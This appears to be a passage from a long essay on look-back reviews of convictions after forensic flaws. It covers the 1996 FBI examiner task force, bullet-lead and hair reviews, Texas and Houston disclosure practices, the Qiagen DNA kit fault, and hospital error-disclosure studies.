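Once a flaw is public, someone has to decide how many old cases to reopen. A narrow review can be the right choice, though it often looks like self-protection. Post Office staff worried about front-page coverage when they discussed how far back to look, and the lawyers hired by the university in Chicago defended methods that a state commission later criticized. But two of the people who argued most carefully for leaving old decisions alone had no laboratory to protect.

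### The case for leaving decisions alone

In 1963 the law professor Paul Bator made the classic argument for limiting review, writing about habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a court to examine whether the detention is lawful. He argued that no court can be certain it got the facts right, including a court that rehears a case, so if the possibility of error were enough to reopen a case, no case would ever end. Bator therefore wanted later courts to ask whether the first one had given the prisoner a full and fair hearing. A prisoner who had received one and still claimed innocence could ask the governor for clemency.

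Bator also argued that rehearing old cases leaves judges and lawyers less time for new ones, and that a judge who expects others to redo the work may take less care over it. He thought that at some point everyone involved, including the prisoner, needs to be able to treat the case as settled.

In 1970 Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, argued that, with some exceptions, courts should hear a late challenge to a conviction only from a prisoner who could make a plausible case for innocence. He complained that courts were spending their time on prisoners who did not even claim to be innocent, and he feared that the few deserving petitions would get lost. Under his test, a court would weigh all the evidence, including anything that had emerged since the trial, and decide whether there was a fair probability that a jury would have had a reasonable doubt.

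The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Bator's approach in *Fay v. Noia* (1963), holding that "conventional notions of finality" must not defeat the federal policy of protecting constitutional rights. Later decisions moved back toward finality, and since 1996 federal law has given most prisoners one year to file a federal habeas petition, with some exceptions. Many states have deadlines too, which a prisoner can easily miss if nobody tells him that a test was flawed.

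Suppose that 1,000 convictions relied on a flawed test and that a correct test would have changed 20 of them. A careful reviewer finds 18 of the 20 but also raises doubts about 5 percent of the sound convictions, which is 49 cases. Nearly three in four flagged cases are then false alarms. In each one, a victim's family learns that the case may return to court, and prosecutors have to look for witnesses who may have moved or died. If a court orders a retrial that prosecutors can no longer hold, a guilty person may go free. The reviewer has also spent most of the time on results that were right.

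These are good reasons to be careful about reopening judgments, but neither man's argument protects an organization that concealed a flaw. Bator's argument depends on the defendant having had a full and fair hearing, which arguably didn't happen if a laboratory withheld its failed tests. Friendly's test would allow new evidence that a forensic method was unsound if it cast doubt on the defendant's guilt. Both arguments are also much weaker as reasons not to tell people about a flaw. A letter to a convicted person may raise false hopes, but it doesn't reopen the judgment unless that person goes to court and a judge agrees to hear the claim.

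### How a materiality test works

Courts use materiality to decide which judgments to reopen. *Brady* requires a reasonable probability of a different result, and the Supreme Court explained in *Kyles* that a defendant meets this standard if the withheld information undermines confidence in the verdict. The defendant does not have to show that an acquittal was more likely than not, or that the remaining evidence was too weak to convict. The judge has to consider all the withheld information together, because several minor items can collectively undermine confidence in the verdict.

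The weak calibration solution in the drunk-driving example, which made readings about 15 percent too high, would be material for some drivers and not for others. It pushed the driver in the example over the legal limit, so it is material to that driver's guilt. Someone with a reported 0.23 really had 0.20 and was over the limit either way. Someone with a reported 0.17 really had 0.148 and was also over the limit, but if the state increases the penalty at 0.15, the flaw is material to the punishment.

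The effect of an error usually can't be calculated so simply. When an expert has exaggerated the significance of hair evidence, someone has to guess how much the jury relied on that testimony. In court, a judge makes that guess after hearing from both sides, but in a look-back review, the prosecutor's office that won the case often makes it first, and alone. Prosecutors know the file, but they usually believe the defendant is guilty, and they can't know what a defense lawyer would have done with the information. If they decide that the evidence was immaterial, the review of that case normally ends, and the defendant may never learn that it took place.

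### The task force on 13 FBI examiners

A US Justice Department task force ran a review of this kind from January 1996 to 2004. In 1994 Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist in the FBI laboratory, had alleged that colleagues testified outside their expertise, reached conclusions without scientific support and fabricated evidence. In April 1997 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, confirmed some of the allegations and rejected others. The task force then concentrated on 13 examiners it believed the inspector general had criticized, including Whitehurst.

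Years later the same watchdog, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, went through the task force's files and described its procedure in *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (2014). The FBI searched its databases for the 13 examiners' cases, and its field offices asked police and prosecutors which ones had ended in convictions. The task force then asked the prosecutors, on a form, whether the laboratory evidence had been material. If they said yes, the FBI gave a scientist copies of the examiner's notes, reports and testimony. The scientist's findings went back through the FBI and the task force to the prosecutors, who decided whether the defendant should see them.

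Prosecutors could therefore stop the process twice, while the defendant had no part in it until the end. Attorney General Janet Reno approved the department's decision not to contact defense lawyers. The FBI had also worried, before the 1997 report came out, that a general notice to state prosecutors would "tarnish" the laboratory's reputation. That worry was not unreasonable, because nobody had yet made findings against the laboratory. But even after the findings were public, the task force did not directly ask state attorneys general and district attorneys for help.

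Few cases made it through every stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases involving the 13 examiners | 7,609 |
| Cases with a conviction, including a few sealed cases | 2,893 |
| Cases sent for scientific review | 338 |
| Cases that scientists reviewed | 312 |
| Defendants in the reviewed cases | 402 |
| Defendants known to have received the scientist's findings | 15 |

The last figure is a minimum. Prosecutors said they intended to inform another 43 defendants, and other prosecutors may have informed defendants without telling the task force, which stopped asking for copies of prosecutors' letters in June 2000. The files also contain no count of how many prosecutors called the evidence immaterial. More than 2,500 convictions never reached a scientist, and nobody can say how many of them dropped out of the review for a good reason.

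The scientists reviewed only documents, and nobody re-examined the hairs or fibers. They answered five questions, including whether the examiner's tests had been acceptable by the standards of the time and whether the testimony was consistent with the notes. One of the scientists, Steve Robertson, pointed out that an examiner can write down almost anything and call it a match, so the notes alone could not establish whether a comparison was correct. A senior task force lawyer called the method a "cursory paper review." The FBI had chosen the 14 supposedly independent scientists, and four of them worked in its own laboratory.

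Even so, the scientists found serious problems. Robertson and another outside expert, Cathryn Levine, reviewed 162 cases handled by Michael Malone, a hair and fiber examiner, and faulted about 96 percent of them. Levine resigned after a week. She objected that reviewers had to record on the form whether testimony agreed with the examiner's notes, but not whether it was accurate. The FBI's rules also kept her from reporting Malone to the ethics committee of a professional board they both belonged to.

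The participants said they cut the number of cases partly because they lacked staff. The task force never had more than two lawyers and three paralegals, plus a few interns and office workers, and for seven months the FBI moved its own team to other work. But reading the files took little of the time. Robertson and Levine usually needed about an hour per case, whereas the FBI took an average of 380 days to return a report in any field, partly because it was slow to hire experts and let cases pile up between their visits. At an hour each, one full-time scientist could have read the files for all 2,893 convictions in about a year and a half. Cases in other fields may have taken longer than hair cases, and someone would still have had to find the transcripts, but a much wider review was probably feasible.

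The delays affected Donald Gates, who was serving 20 years to life for a rape and murder. Robertson reviewed Malone's work on the case in 45 minutes in December 2003, more than seven months after the task force had asked for the review. The task force sent his findings to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, which never passed them on. DNA testing proved Gates innocent in 2009, after he had spent 27 years in prison.

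### Cases outside the review

The department and the FBI dropped 18 categories of cases, and some of these exclusions were sensible. A laboratory report can't have influenced a defendant who pleaded guilty before the report existed. A review would also do little for someone whose conviction a court has already overturned. The FBI dropped 27 cases handled by two supervisors whom the inspector general had criticized as managers but not for their own laboratory work.

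The review excluded other categories of cases for reasons unrelated to whether the evidence mattered. It skipped defendants who had died, been deported or been prosecuted abroad. It also skipped 170 "small" cases, in which the defendant had paid a fine, had not gone to prison or should have finished the sentence more than six years earlier. Yet an old conviction can still lengthen a later sentence or lose someone a job. The review also left out cases in which Malone had only confirmed a colleague's hair comparison, and nobody went back to them after the scientists began finding fault with his work in 1999. The FBI counted 448 cases in four of the 18 categories, but the task force kept no count for most of the others.

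Most cases from before 1985 were missing too. The FBI said it had no computer database for those years, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found no sign that anyone had asked what a manual search would require. An FBI note from 1998 refers to a manual log of hair and fiber cases starting in 1982 and a database of explosives reports going back to 1972, so a partial search was possible.

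The decision to search by examiner may have done the most damage. It made sense if the problem was 13 careless or dishonest people, but not if other examiners worked the same way. A July 2002 memo to the head of the department's Criminal Division raised "the specter" that other hair examiners were as sloppy as Malone or had not properly checked his work, and said the FBI had not resolved the question. The watchdog later found at least seven hair examiners who had testified about the probability of a match much as Malone had. Santae Tribble and Kirk Odom fell outside the review because their convictions dated from before 1985 and their examiners were not on the list. Each spent more than 20 years in prison, and DNA tests eventually cleared both.

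### Death row

A review with a small staff has to set priorities, and defendants facing execution were the most obvious one. In August 1997, a senior task force lawyer recommended that the department request expedited review of death row cases. But the FBI's checklist for finding cases had no line for a death sentence, and the FBI took almost five years to identify the 64 defendants on death row.

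Texas executed Benjamin Boyle on April 21, 1997, six days after the inspector general's report on the laboratory came out (four days, according to the 2014 report). The prosecutor later said that without Malone's testimony, Boyle would not have faced the death penalty. Levine spent 16 hours on the file, answered no to all five questions and recommended re-examining the fibers, but nobody did. No one knows whether a court would have spared him. Nobody could have finished a proper review in six days, but a warning to governors and state prosecutors would have taken far less time and given Boyle grounds to ask for a delay.

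States also executed Michael Lockhart in 1997 and Gerald Stano in 1998 before the task force had reviewed their cases. According to the FBI, the examiner had found nothing linking either man to the crimes, so the flaw probably did not matter in their cases, but the task force did not know that when the men were executed.

The task force sent only eight of the 64 defendants' cases to scientists. For 24 of the 64, it did not know whether the evidence was material, because it had not asked the prosecutor or had received no reply. In one case the prosecutor said the evidence was material, and the task force still did not refer it. Two living defendants are known to have received the scientists' findings. One of them, Billy Rae Irick, used them to seek a new trial and lost, so notifying a defendant did not automatically undo a judgment.

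### What the Inspector General conceded

In a summary of its findings, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepted that resource management was "an appropriate consideration" in the department's decisions. But it objected that the department had set out to protect defendants' rights and then excluded people whose rights were at stake. It also said eight years was much too long.

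In its full report, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepted that prosecutors were the right people to judge whether evidence was material. But once a prosecutor had called the evidence material and a scientist had called it unreliable, the Office thought the department should have required federal prosecutors to tell the defendant. It thought the department should also have strongly encouraged state prosecutors, over whom the department had no authority, to do the same.

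The department replied that it had given prosecutors enough guidance and that reviewing files without retesting evidence had met the accreditation standards of the time. When the watchdog asked for those standards, the department did not produce them. It accepted all five recommendations, which included notifying defendants in the roughly 2,900 cases and tracking the notices. The recommendations exempted cases in which a prosecutor had already found the evidence immaterial, unless there was reason to doubt the prosecutor's objectivity. This exemption is hard to defend, because a defendant who receives no notice has no chance to supply such a reason.

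### What a bullet match meant

In bullet-lead comparison, the FBI's method was itself the problem, so a list of bad examiners would have been useless. The FBI used the method when nobody had recovered a gun or when a bullet was too damaged for examiners to compare the marks on it. Chemists measured the trace elements in the lead of a crime-scene bullet and compared them with those in bullets linked to a suspect. In a press release, the FBI (2007) counted about 2,500 such cases from the early 1980s through 2004. Prosecutors introduced the results at trial in fewer than 20 percent of them.

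Ammunition makers melt lead in huge batches, much of it from old car batteries. The FBI assumed that each batch had its own chemical makeup, and examiners called two bullets a match if their measurements agreed within a margin of error. The FBI first measured antimony, arsenic and copper, and in 1996 it added bismuth, cadmium, tin and silver. Measuring more elements should make coincidental matches rarer, but Solomon (2007) reported in *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes*, a Washington Post article, that the FBI doubled the margin at the same time. Clifford Spiegelman, a statistician who reviewed the method, said the seven elements had caught too few suspects, so the FBI "chose to use a bigger net."

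Even an accurate match did not connect a bullet to a particular box. Bullets from different batches can have the same composition, and an FBI study in 1991 found identical bullets packaged 15 months apart. The study also found that a single box often held bullets of several compositions. By 2001, the metallurgists William Tobin and Erik Randich had found that bullets from one batch can differ too, because the composition changes slightly during manufacturing.

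Batches can also be very large. The FBI estimated the maximum at 1.3 million .22-caliber bullets, but the National Research Council (NRC), part of the National Academies, put it as high as 35 million, enough to fill 700,000 boxes of 50 cartridges. Tobin, who had worked in the FBI laboratory, bought ammunition at several stores in Alaska and found that one community often had many bullets with the same composition and date. A match could therefore point to many of a suspect's neighbors as well. An FBI examiner nevertheless told a Florida jury that in his opinion all the bullets "came from the same box of ammunition."

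Tobin began testifying for defendants after he retired, and in 2002 the laboratory's director, Dwight Adams, asked the NRC to evaluate the method. In February 2004 the NRC reported that the chemical measurements were sound but the statistics and interpretation were not. The available data did not support any claim that a bullet came from a particular box. On the day the report came out, the lawyer Barry Scheck (2004), in *NACDL, Innocence Project call for reopening cases in light of National Academies*, commended the FBI for requesting the study and called for reopening old cases. The FBI studied the recommendations for 14 months and permanently ended the test in September 2005.

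### The letters of 2005

The FBI was less open about old cases than it had been in seeking outside advice. It sent a letter to about 300 police agencies and crime laboratories, and to national associations of prosecutors and defense lawyers, asking recipients to pass it to any prosecutor with a relevant case. A convicted person would usually hear of the problem only if an agency forwarded the letter and the prosecutor then told the defense. FBI managers later said they had expected publicity to alert defense lawyers and their clients.

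The letters also played down the problem. In public, the FBI said it "still firmly supports the scientific foundation of bullet lead analysis," although the laboratory's director had written in an internal memo that summer that "we cannot afford to be misleading to a jury." The letters said that the effect on past reports "remains unaddressed." But in March 2005 Marc LeBeau, who headed the chemistry unit, had rechecked 436 cases with one of the NRC's recommended methods and found at least seven that would now have a different result.

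An organization that defines its flaw narrowly will find few affected cases, however carefully it checks. The result of LeBeau's recheck, seven out of 436, or 1.6 percent, seems to support a narrow review. But LeBeau noted that other methods would change "a lot more," and one of them changed most of the results in a sample of 100 bullets. His recheck also counted only cases in which two bullets no longer matched. The NRC had also objected to what examiners said a match meant, and this could affect a case even if the bullets still matched.

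The FBI also provided affidavits in at least two cases to help prosecutors defend convictions. One gave 1.3 million as the maximum number of bullets in a batch. The deputy laboratory director had written in a May 2005 email that the FBI's estimate "may be totally misleading." The government resisted releasing the list of cases and at one point asked for $70,000 to search for the documents. Meanwhile, prisoners typically had two to four years to appeal on new scientific evidence, and that time was running out.

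In November 2007, when the Post and *60 Minutes* published a joint investigation, the FBI conceded that its messages might not have been clear enough or reached the right people. It asked prosecutors for trial transcripts, arranged for scientific and legal experts at the FBI and the Justice Department to review them, and promised to notify the prosecutors in affected cases individually. Defense groups formed their own task force to help. NACDL's *Innocence Network and National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers Announce Joint Task Force* (2007) urged the FBI to notify defendants and their lawyers as well.

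According to the Innocence Project's *Three Freed, and FBI Continues to Review Ballistic Cases*, the FBI eventually notified prosecutors in 187 cases that its experts' testimony had gone beyond the science. By then, courts had overturned at least three convictions. People who think convictions should stay final could reasonably cite that small number. Some defendants had strong evidence against them. A New Jersey court reversed Michael Behn's conviction, but he was convicted again at a second trial without the bullet evidence.

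Courts do not always reopen a case, even when the evidence is strong. Lee Wayne Hunt was serving life in North Carolina for two murders. Bullet analysis was the only forensic evidence against him, and prosecutors later agreed that it was unreliable. After Hunt's co-defendant died, the man's lawyer revealed that his client had confessed to killing both victims alone. According to NACDL, the judge dismissed the bullet evidence as irrelevant and held that he could not consider the confession. In another North Carolina murder case, a juror swore that she would have had a reasonable doubt without the bullet evidence. Few defendants have such direct proof that the evidence mattered to the verdict, so the number of overturned convictions is a poor measure of how many verdicts the flaw influenced.

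### A hair review with defense partners

By 2012, DNA tests had contradicted FBI hair examiners in the cases of Gates, Tribble and Odom. At Tribble's trial, the prosecutor had suggested there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair* reports that none of the 13 hairs was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

The hair review that began that year gave the Innocence Project and NACDL partial control. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an article in The Champion by NACDL's executive director, Norman Reimer, sets out the terms. Once the parties had agreed on what counted as an error, the FBI and the defense groups reviewed the material independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The Justice Department took responsibility for ensuring that defendants or their lawyers received notice.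 One notice reproduced by Cole and colleagues included a sheet where reviewers had marked the types of error in that defendant's case.

The FBI also offered free DNA testing if a court ordered it or a prosecutor requested it. In federal cases, the Justice Department agreed not to argue that a defendant had missed a deadline or should have raised the issue earlier. Judges still had to decide whether the testimony had mattered, so the waiver was consistent with much of the argument for keeping convictions final. It did not apply in state courts, which have their own deadlines.

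By March 2015, the FBI had reviewed only about 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases the government had identified, largely because transcripts from decades-old trials were hard to find. The partners agreed to publish nothing until they had reviewed a certain number of cases. Without the unreleased transcripts and case names, outsiders can't check how the reviewers classified a statement or whether a particular defendant received notice.

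The review also left out the state and local examiners whom the FBI's examiners had trained. When The Champion published Reimer's article, efforts to audit state cases were under way in Texas, New York, North Carolina and Massachusetts. Cole and colleagues examined 118 exonerations in which hair comparison had pointed to the defendant. FBI examiners had supplied the evidence in 19 of them, and other examiners in 99. Exonerations are not a random sample of convictions, but these figures suggest that a review limited to the FBI missed most of the wrongful convictions involving hair comparison.

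### Sound limits and convenient ones

A limit on a review is easiest to defend if it excludes only cases the flaw could not have affected. That standard justifies leaving out a defendant who pleaded guilty before the laboratory reported, but not someone who has died or been deported, or whose file is on paper. A staff shortage can justify reviewing death row cases first, then those of other prisoners, then those of people who have served their sentences, but the task force used the shortage to exclude whole categories permanently.

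Prosecutors' judgments of materiality are a harder case, because someone has to sort thousands of files and prosecutors can do it faster than a stranger could. But if a prosecutor wrongly calls hair evidence immaterial, an innocent person may stay in prison without ever learning that the evidence was in doubt. The opposite mistake wastes only about an hour of a scientist's time. It would have been reasonable to let prosecutors decide which files the scientists read first, as long as the defense received notice in every case.

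Sharing control with defense groups most changed how reviewers defined an error and how defendants found out about it. The FBI had chosen the earlier task force's scientists and written their questions, and in 2005 it alone had decided how to describe the problem with bullet lead. In the hair review, it had to agree on a definition of error with people who represented defendants. The plan also included notice to the defense from the start, regardless of a prosecutor's private view of the case.

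The defense groups may not deserve all the credit. DNA had already proved the FBI's examiners wrong in three cases, and in 2012 both the press and a member of Congress were asking about the old task force. The FBI might have run a broader review without partners, though its record with bullet lead gives little reason to think so. Outside the FBI's own cases, the partners could only urge the states to audit the examiners the FBI had trained.

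## What happened when organizations disclosed flaws early

The FBI reviewed its examiners' old cases only after a whistleblower, outside scientists or DNA tests had exposed problems with their work. Those reviews can't show what happens to an organization that reports a flaw before outsiders find it. The cost view assumes the consequences are severe, but institutions might reduce them by being lenient with laboratories that come forward, or make concealment riskier by searching for flaws themselves. A few forensic bodies have tried one or both. Researchers in other fields have also measured what happened to hospitals and scientists that admitted errors.

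### The duty to report in Texas

Texas created its Forensic Science Commission in 2005. The governor appoints its nine members, who include scientists, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. State law requires crime laboratories to report professional negligence or misconduct to the commission, and anyone else can file a complaint. The commission had received 416 self-disclosures and 409 complaints by November 2025, according to its *Fourteenth Annual Report* (2025). It had seven full-time employees and spent about $716,000 a year in state money and license fees.

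A laboratory that reports an incident normally explains the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The commission's members then vote at a public meeting to close the matter, ask for more information or investigate. An investigation can include re-examining other work that may have the same problem, and the commission can make the laboratory pay. It can also suspend or revoke an analyst's license. But the statute keeps the commission's written reports out of civil and criminal trials, which makes reporting an incident somewhat less dangerous for the laboratory.

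Most self-disclosures have mild consequences. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) for April list eight. The commission closed six without further action and postponed two. In one of the six, the Corpus Christi police laboratory reported that an examiner had misidentified a fingerprint, and the commission commended the laboratory for its thorough analysis of the cause. Other reports were about mold on a piece of evidence and a missing dollar bill with 0.16 grams of methamphetamine on it. Reporting small incidents like these may make it easier to report a serious one, because the staff already know the procedure and have seen that it seldom ends in punishment.

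Disclosure in Texas has also reached defendants, whom the Justice Department's task force on 13 FBI examiners mostly left out. A state laboratory in Houston reported one of its own analysts, and the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Texas Department of Public Safety Houston Regional Crime Laboratory Self-Disclosure* (2013) includes as exhibits an email alert to police and prosecutors, a memo to prosecutors and judges, and the district attorney's letter to defendants.

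The duty works less well for method flaws, since a laboratory that believes in its method has nothing to report. The commission learned of one such problem from Kevin Schuette, a defendant whom a state laboratory's test had helped convict. He complained that the laboratory's instrument had converted THCA, a legal cannabis compound, into illegal delta-9 THC during the test. The commission dismissed his complaint in January 2025. In April it reopened the case, adopted a report with guidance on how laboratories should report such results, and referred his case and similar ones to a state office that represents people challenging convictions. Nobody knows how many other incidents laboratories have failed to report, so the 416 self-disclosures don't measure how well they comply.

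### Disguised samples in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over the city police department's laboratory work in 2014, looks for errors by testing its analysts without telling them. Staff in its quality division study how each section receives evidence, then make up a case with a known answer and submit it like any other. The center said in a statement that its blind tests went beyond what accreditation required (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

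The center submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests. But disguising tests this well can lead to mistakes. At the April 2025 meeting, the commission also considered a report that the center had accidentally uploaded two made-up DNA profiles to the national database that police search for suspects. The commission took no further action.

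Blind tests are well suited to finding a fault like the weak calibration solution in the drunk-driving example. If the quality division knows that a blood sample contains 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 milliliters and the laboratory reports 0.092, something is wrong with the measurement, however careful the chemist was. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases that the center submitted between September 2015 and July 2018. In 228 of them, the blood contained alcohol at one of five target levels. The blood in the other 89 contained no alcohol, and the laboratory correctly found none in any of them.

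A perfect score on 89 samples does not show that errors are rare. If the laboratory wrongly found alcohol in 3.3 percent of clean samples, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 89 right in a row. The center would need about 3,000 clean samples without an error to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.

The center's firearms examiners also made no outright mistakes in 51 blind cases, which involved 570 determinations between December 2015 and June 2021. But when the correct answer was either that two items came from the same gun or that they didn't, the examiners called 40.3 percent of comparisons inconclusive. This caution may have been right, since some evidence is too poor for a firm answer, but examiners who decline to answer hard questions will make few errors. Blind tests also can't show whether an examiner would exaggerate the result to a jury,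 as the FBI's hair examiners did.

### The DNA kits that failed without a visible error

In 2024 the blind tests helped the center trace a fault that had started in a factory. Houston was sending some of its DNA work to Signature Science, a private laboratory in Austin that extracted DNA with kits made by the Germany-based company Qiagen. During extraction, DNA sticks to magnetic beads while a machine washes everything else away. It sticks only if the surrounding liquid is salty and its pH, a measure of acidity, is low enough.

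Stout and Ziemak (2025) describe how the center noticed the problem in *Qiagen EZ1/EZ2 Investigator Kit Issues*. Some stains that had tested positive for blood in Houston were coming back from Austin with little or no DNA. This happened with 7 of 247 blood samples (2.8 percent) between November 2022 and May 2024, and with 37 of 258 (14.3 percent) between June and August 2024.

Blood contains plenty of DNA, so a missing result is suspicious, but a swab from a door handle may contain none, so a failed test would not surprise an analyst. Only samples with a known answer could show whether the kits were also failing on such traces. The center found nine blind cases of this kind in which Signature Science had recovered no DNA or too little to interpret. When Houston's own staff retested the samples, they found more DNA in all nine than the first test had, and every result was interpretable.

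Most of the odd results came from one production lot. Signature Science had processed its 43 affected samples on six dates, in 13 batches, with three analysts and five instruments, so a careless analyst or broken machine was an unlikely cause. Qiagen later acknowledged that some kits contained a liquid with a pH of 8.5, above the acceptable range of 7.4 to 7.6.

Qiagen's own checks had found nothing. Texas Public Radio's *Faulty tests spur questions about DNA findings in criminal cases in Texas* (2025) reported that, according to Houston, the company tested 36 cartridges from lots averaging 83,000. If 1 percent of the cartridges in a lot are bad, a random sample of 36 has only about a 30 percent chance of including one. Stout and Ziemak recommended testing at least 235 for 95 percent confidence, but by the usual calculation, 235 gives about 91 percent, and 95 percent requires a sample of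 nearly 300.

But the factory's test may have been too easy, which may have mattered more than the sample size. The share of odd results in Houston's blood samples had risen by more than 11 percentage points. If even one cartridge in ten was bad, a sample of 36 would have included at least one about 98 percent of the time, unless the bad ones were bunched together. Stout and Ziemak suggested using less DNA in the test, since a weak cartridge can still pass if there is plenty of DNA to recover.

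Houston is a good example of disclosure, but not an especially fast one. The suspicious results dated from the summer of 2024, and the Houston center raised them with Qiagen that year. It also paused its work with Signature Science, which ran 340 samples to rule out its own instruments and staff as the cause. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Forensic Science Commission QIAGEN Issue Bulletin*, a Texas laboratory reported the problem to the commission in March 2025. Peter Stout, who heads the center, presented the evidence in public on April 11, and the center also informed the county's district attorney.

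Qiagen told its customers in stages. It began investigating in August 2024, after three complaints in a month, and changed its production in October. Letters seen by Texas Public Radio show that Qiagen contacted Signature Science and other laboratories that October, but according to Stout and Ziemak, it did not write to all its North American customers until April 3, 2025. That letter omitted the lot behind most of Signature Science's odd results. Qiagen said that it had received fewer than ten complaints nationwide and saw no indication of a broader issue. But complaints are a poor guide to this fault, because a laboratory that finds no DNA on a door handle usually has no reason to complain.

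The state laboratory in Austin began reviewing 700 cases, Houston expected to review hundreds more, and the laboratories had to pay for the retesting. Houston normally uses about half of a sample, which leaves the rest for retesting. Dan Krane, a professor who consults on forensic testing, warned that very small samples, such as swabs from gun cartridges, may be impossible to retest.

This disclosure probably did the Houston center less harm than admitting a fault of its own would have, because the center could blame a supplier and the disclosure reflected well on its quality program. ABC13 later reported that allegedly faulty work by a former employee of the center might affect more than 550 criminal cases, including the one over the murder of the rapper Takeoff. The center said it had dismissed her partly because she had failed a proficiency test. Its willingness to report the kits doesn't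 prove that it would be as open about a flaw in its own methods, though its reports to the commission suggest that it discloses at least its smaller mistakes.

### What accreditation requires

Accreditors judge most crime laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. The standard has rules for "nonconforming work", which is work that departs from the laboratory's own procedures or its agreement with the customer. Under the 2017 edition, the laboratory must name who is responsible for such work, stop or repeat it where necessary, and withhold reports if the risk calls for it. The laboratory must also judge how serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results. Where necessary, it must notify the customer and recall the work. If the problem could recur, it must look for the cause and correct it.

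A laboratory that followed these rules would conduct a look-back review whenever it found a serious flaw. But the laboratory itself sets the risk levels, judges the flaw's significance and decides whether it needs to notify anyone. The customer is usually the police or a prosecutor, so the laboratory can comply without telling a defendant. The definition can also miss flaws in methods, because work conforms if an analyst faithfully follows a bad procedure that the customer has accepted. The standard has separate requirements for validating methods, but these help only if the validation was good and somebody acts on the results.

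Accreditors visit periodically, usually after giving notice, and look at a selection of records. The Colorado laboratory passed an on-site assessment five months before an intern happened to find Woods's deleted data. An assessor who sees that every file has a reviewer's signature may not learn that the reviewer checked only a spreadsheet the analyst could edit.

The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave legal powers to the regulator for England and Wales, which had published standards since 2008 but could not enforce them. The act created a statutory code of practice, which took effect in October 2023, and courts can take breaches of it into account. The regulator can investigate anyone whose forensic work may pose a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice, demand documents, and issue a notice requiring changes or forbidding further work until they are made. The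 decision about which problems are serious is therefore no longer entirely up to the laboratory. The powers are too recent for anyone to have measured whether they reveal more flaws.

### Published error counts in the Netherlands

A laboratory can also publish its errors before a scandal. In *Error Rates in Forensic DNA Analysis* (2014), Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak reported the quality failures that the Netherlands Forensic Institute had recorded in its DNA department from 2008 to 2012. They defined the types of error, counted them and assessed the actual or potential harm from each. The frequency of failures stayed roughly constant over the five years and was comparable to published figures from clinical and genetic testing laboratories.

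Contamination and human error were the most common causes. Staff could correct most of the human errors, but contamination of a crime sample was often irreversible. The institute caught most known contamination before it sent out a report. In a very small number of cases it discovered a crucial error afterwards, sometimes with severe consequences. Many of those errors arose after the laboratory analysis, when staff were interpreting or reporting the results.

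Regular publication probably makes each new admission less damaging, because readers already know that the laboratory makes mistakes. It may also make returning to secrecy harder, since people would notice if the figures stopped. The paper does not test either effect. Its counts include only the failures that staff noticed and recorded, so a laboratory with a better reporting culture can appear to make more errors than a careless one. A flaw in a method that everyone uses won't appear in the figures if nobody knows about it.

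The three scientists warned against using the average rate in an individual case, because a court needs to know how likely an undetected error is in that particular case. They wanted laboratories to give that probability separately from the match probability when a court asked or there were signs of an error. If one person in a billion would match by chance, but the laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance of mixing up the samples, a mix-up is by far the more likely explanation for a false match.

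### Hospitals that told patients

None of these forensic institutions has measured whether a laboratory that admits a flaw ends up better off. The best-known figures on that question come from hospitals. Lawyers long advised doctors to say nothing after a medical error, for fear that an apology would bring a lawsuit. In July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting fault and offering compensation when an internal investigation found an error. When an investigation found none, the health system explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

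Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change, covering July 1995 to September 2007. They adjusted the number of claims for the number of hospital stays and outpatient visits:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
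| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim, in years | 1.36 | 0.95 |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs fell by about 59 percent relative to the health system's revenue. Staff also reported far more incidents to the hospital's risk managers, from 2,660 in fiscal year 2001 to 15,650 in 2008. Reporting was already rising before 2001, but the increase suggests that staff did not respond to the new policy by hiding problems. For a crime laboratory, continued reporting by staff might matter more than the savings, because managers can disclose only the problems they know about.

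The study had no comparison hospital, so its figures may partly reflect statewide changes. Michigan had limited malpractice damages in 1994 and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims across the state declined from 2000 to 2007. The health system's costs were about 39 percent below its own actuaries' forecast for 2003 to 2008, which suggests that the program had some effect, but a forecast is a weak substitute for a control group. Most of the study's authors also worked at the University of Michigan.

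Even if the program caused the savings, disclosure alone may not have, because the program also offered patients money and tried to prevent further errors. Kachalia and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to a hospital that discloses errors without offering compensation. The university also employed nearly all of its doctors and owned the company that insured them, so it could settle in its own name and spare individual doctors the blame. The number of patients who received compensation fell from about 53 a year to 32. The hospital may have made fewer errors, or an explanation may have satisfied more patients, but the data can't rule out that some injured patients got an apology when they should have been paid.

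Michigan's experience is evidence against the prediction that disclosure raises costs, at least for a hospital that investigates quickly and offers to pay. Kachalia and colleagues cite a model by other researchers that predicted higher costs, and the argument for it was good. Most patients who suffer a negligent injury never claim anything, often because they don't know that anyone made a mistake, so telling all of them could bring more new claims than the apologies prevent.

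### The dispute over Massachusetts

A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), tried to supply the missing control group by comparing Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar program with hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the participating hospitals, and no hospital's trends got worse. In its summary of the study, the US health research agency's AHRQ PSNet called it the most robust analysis to date in support of such programs.

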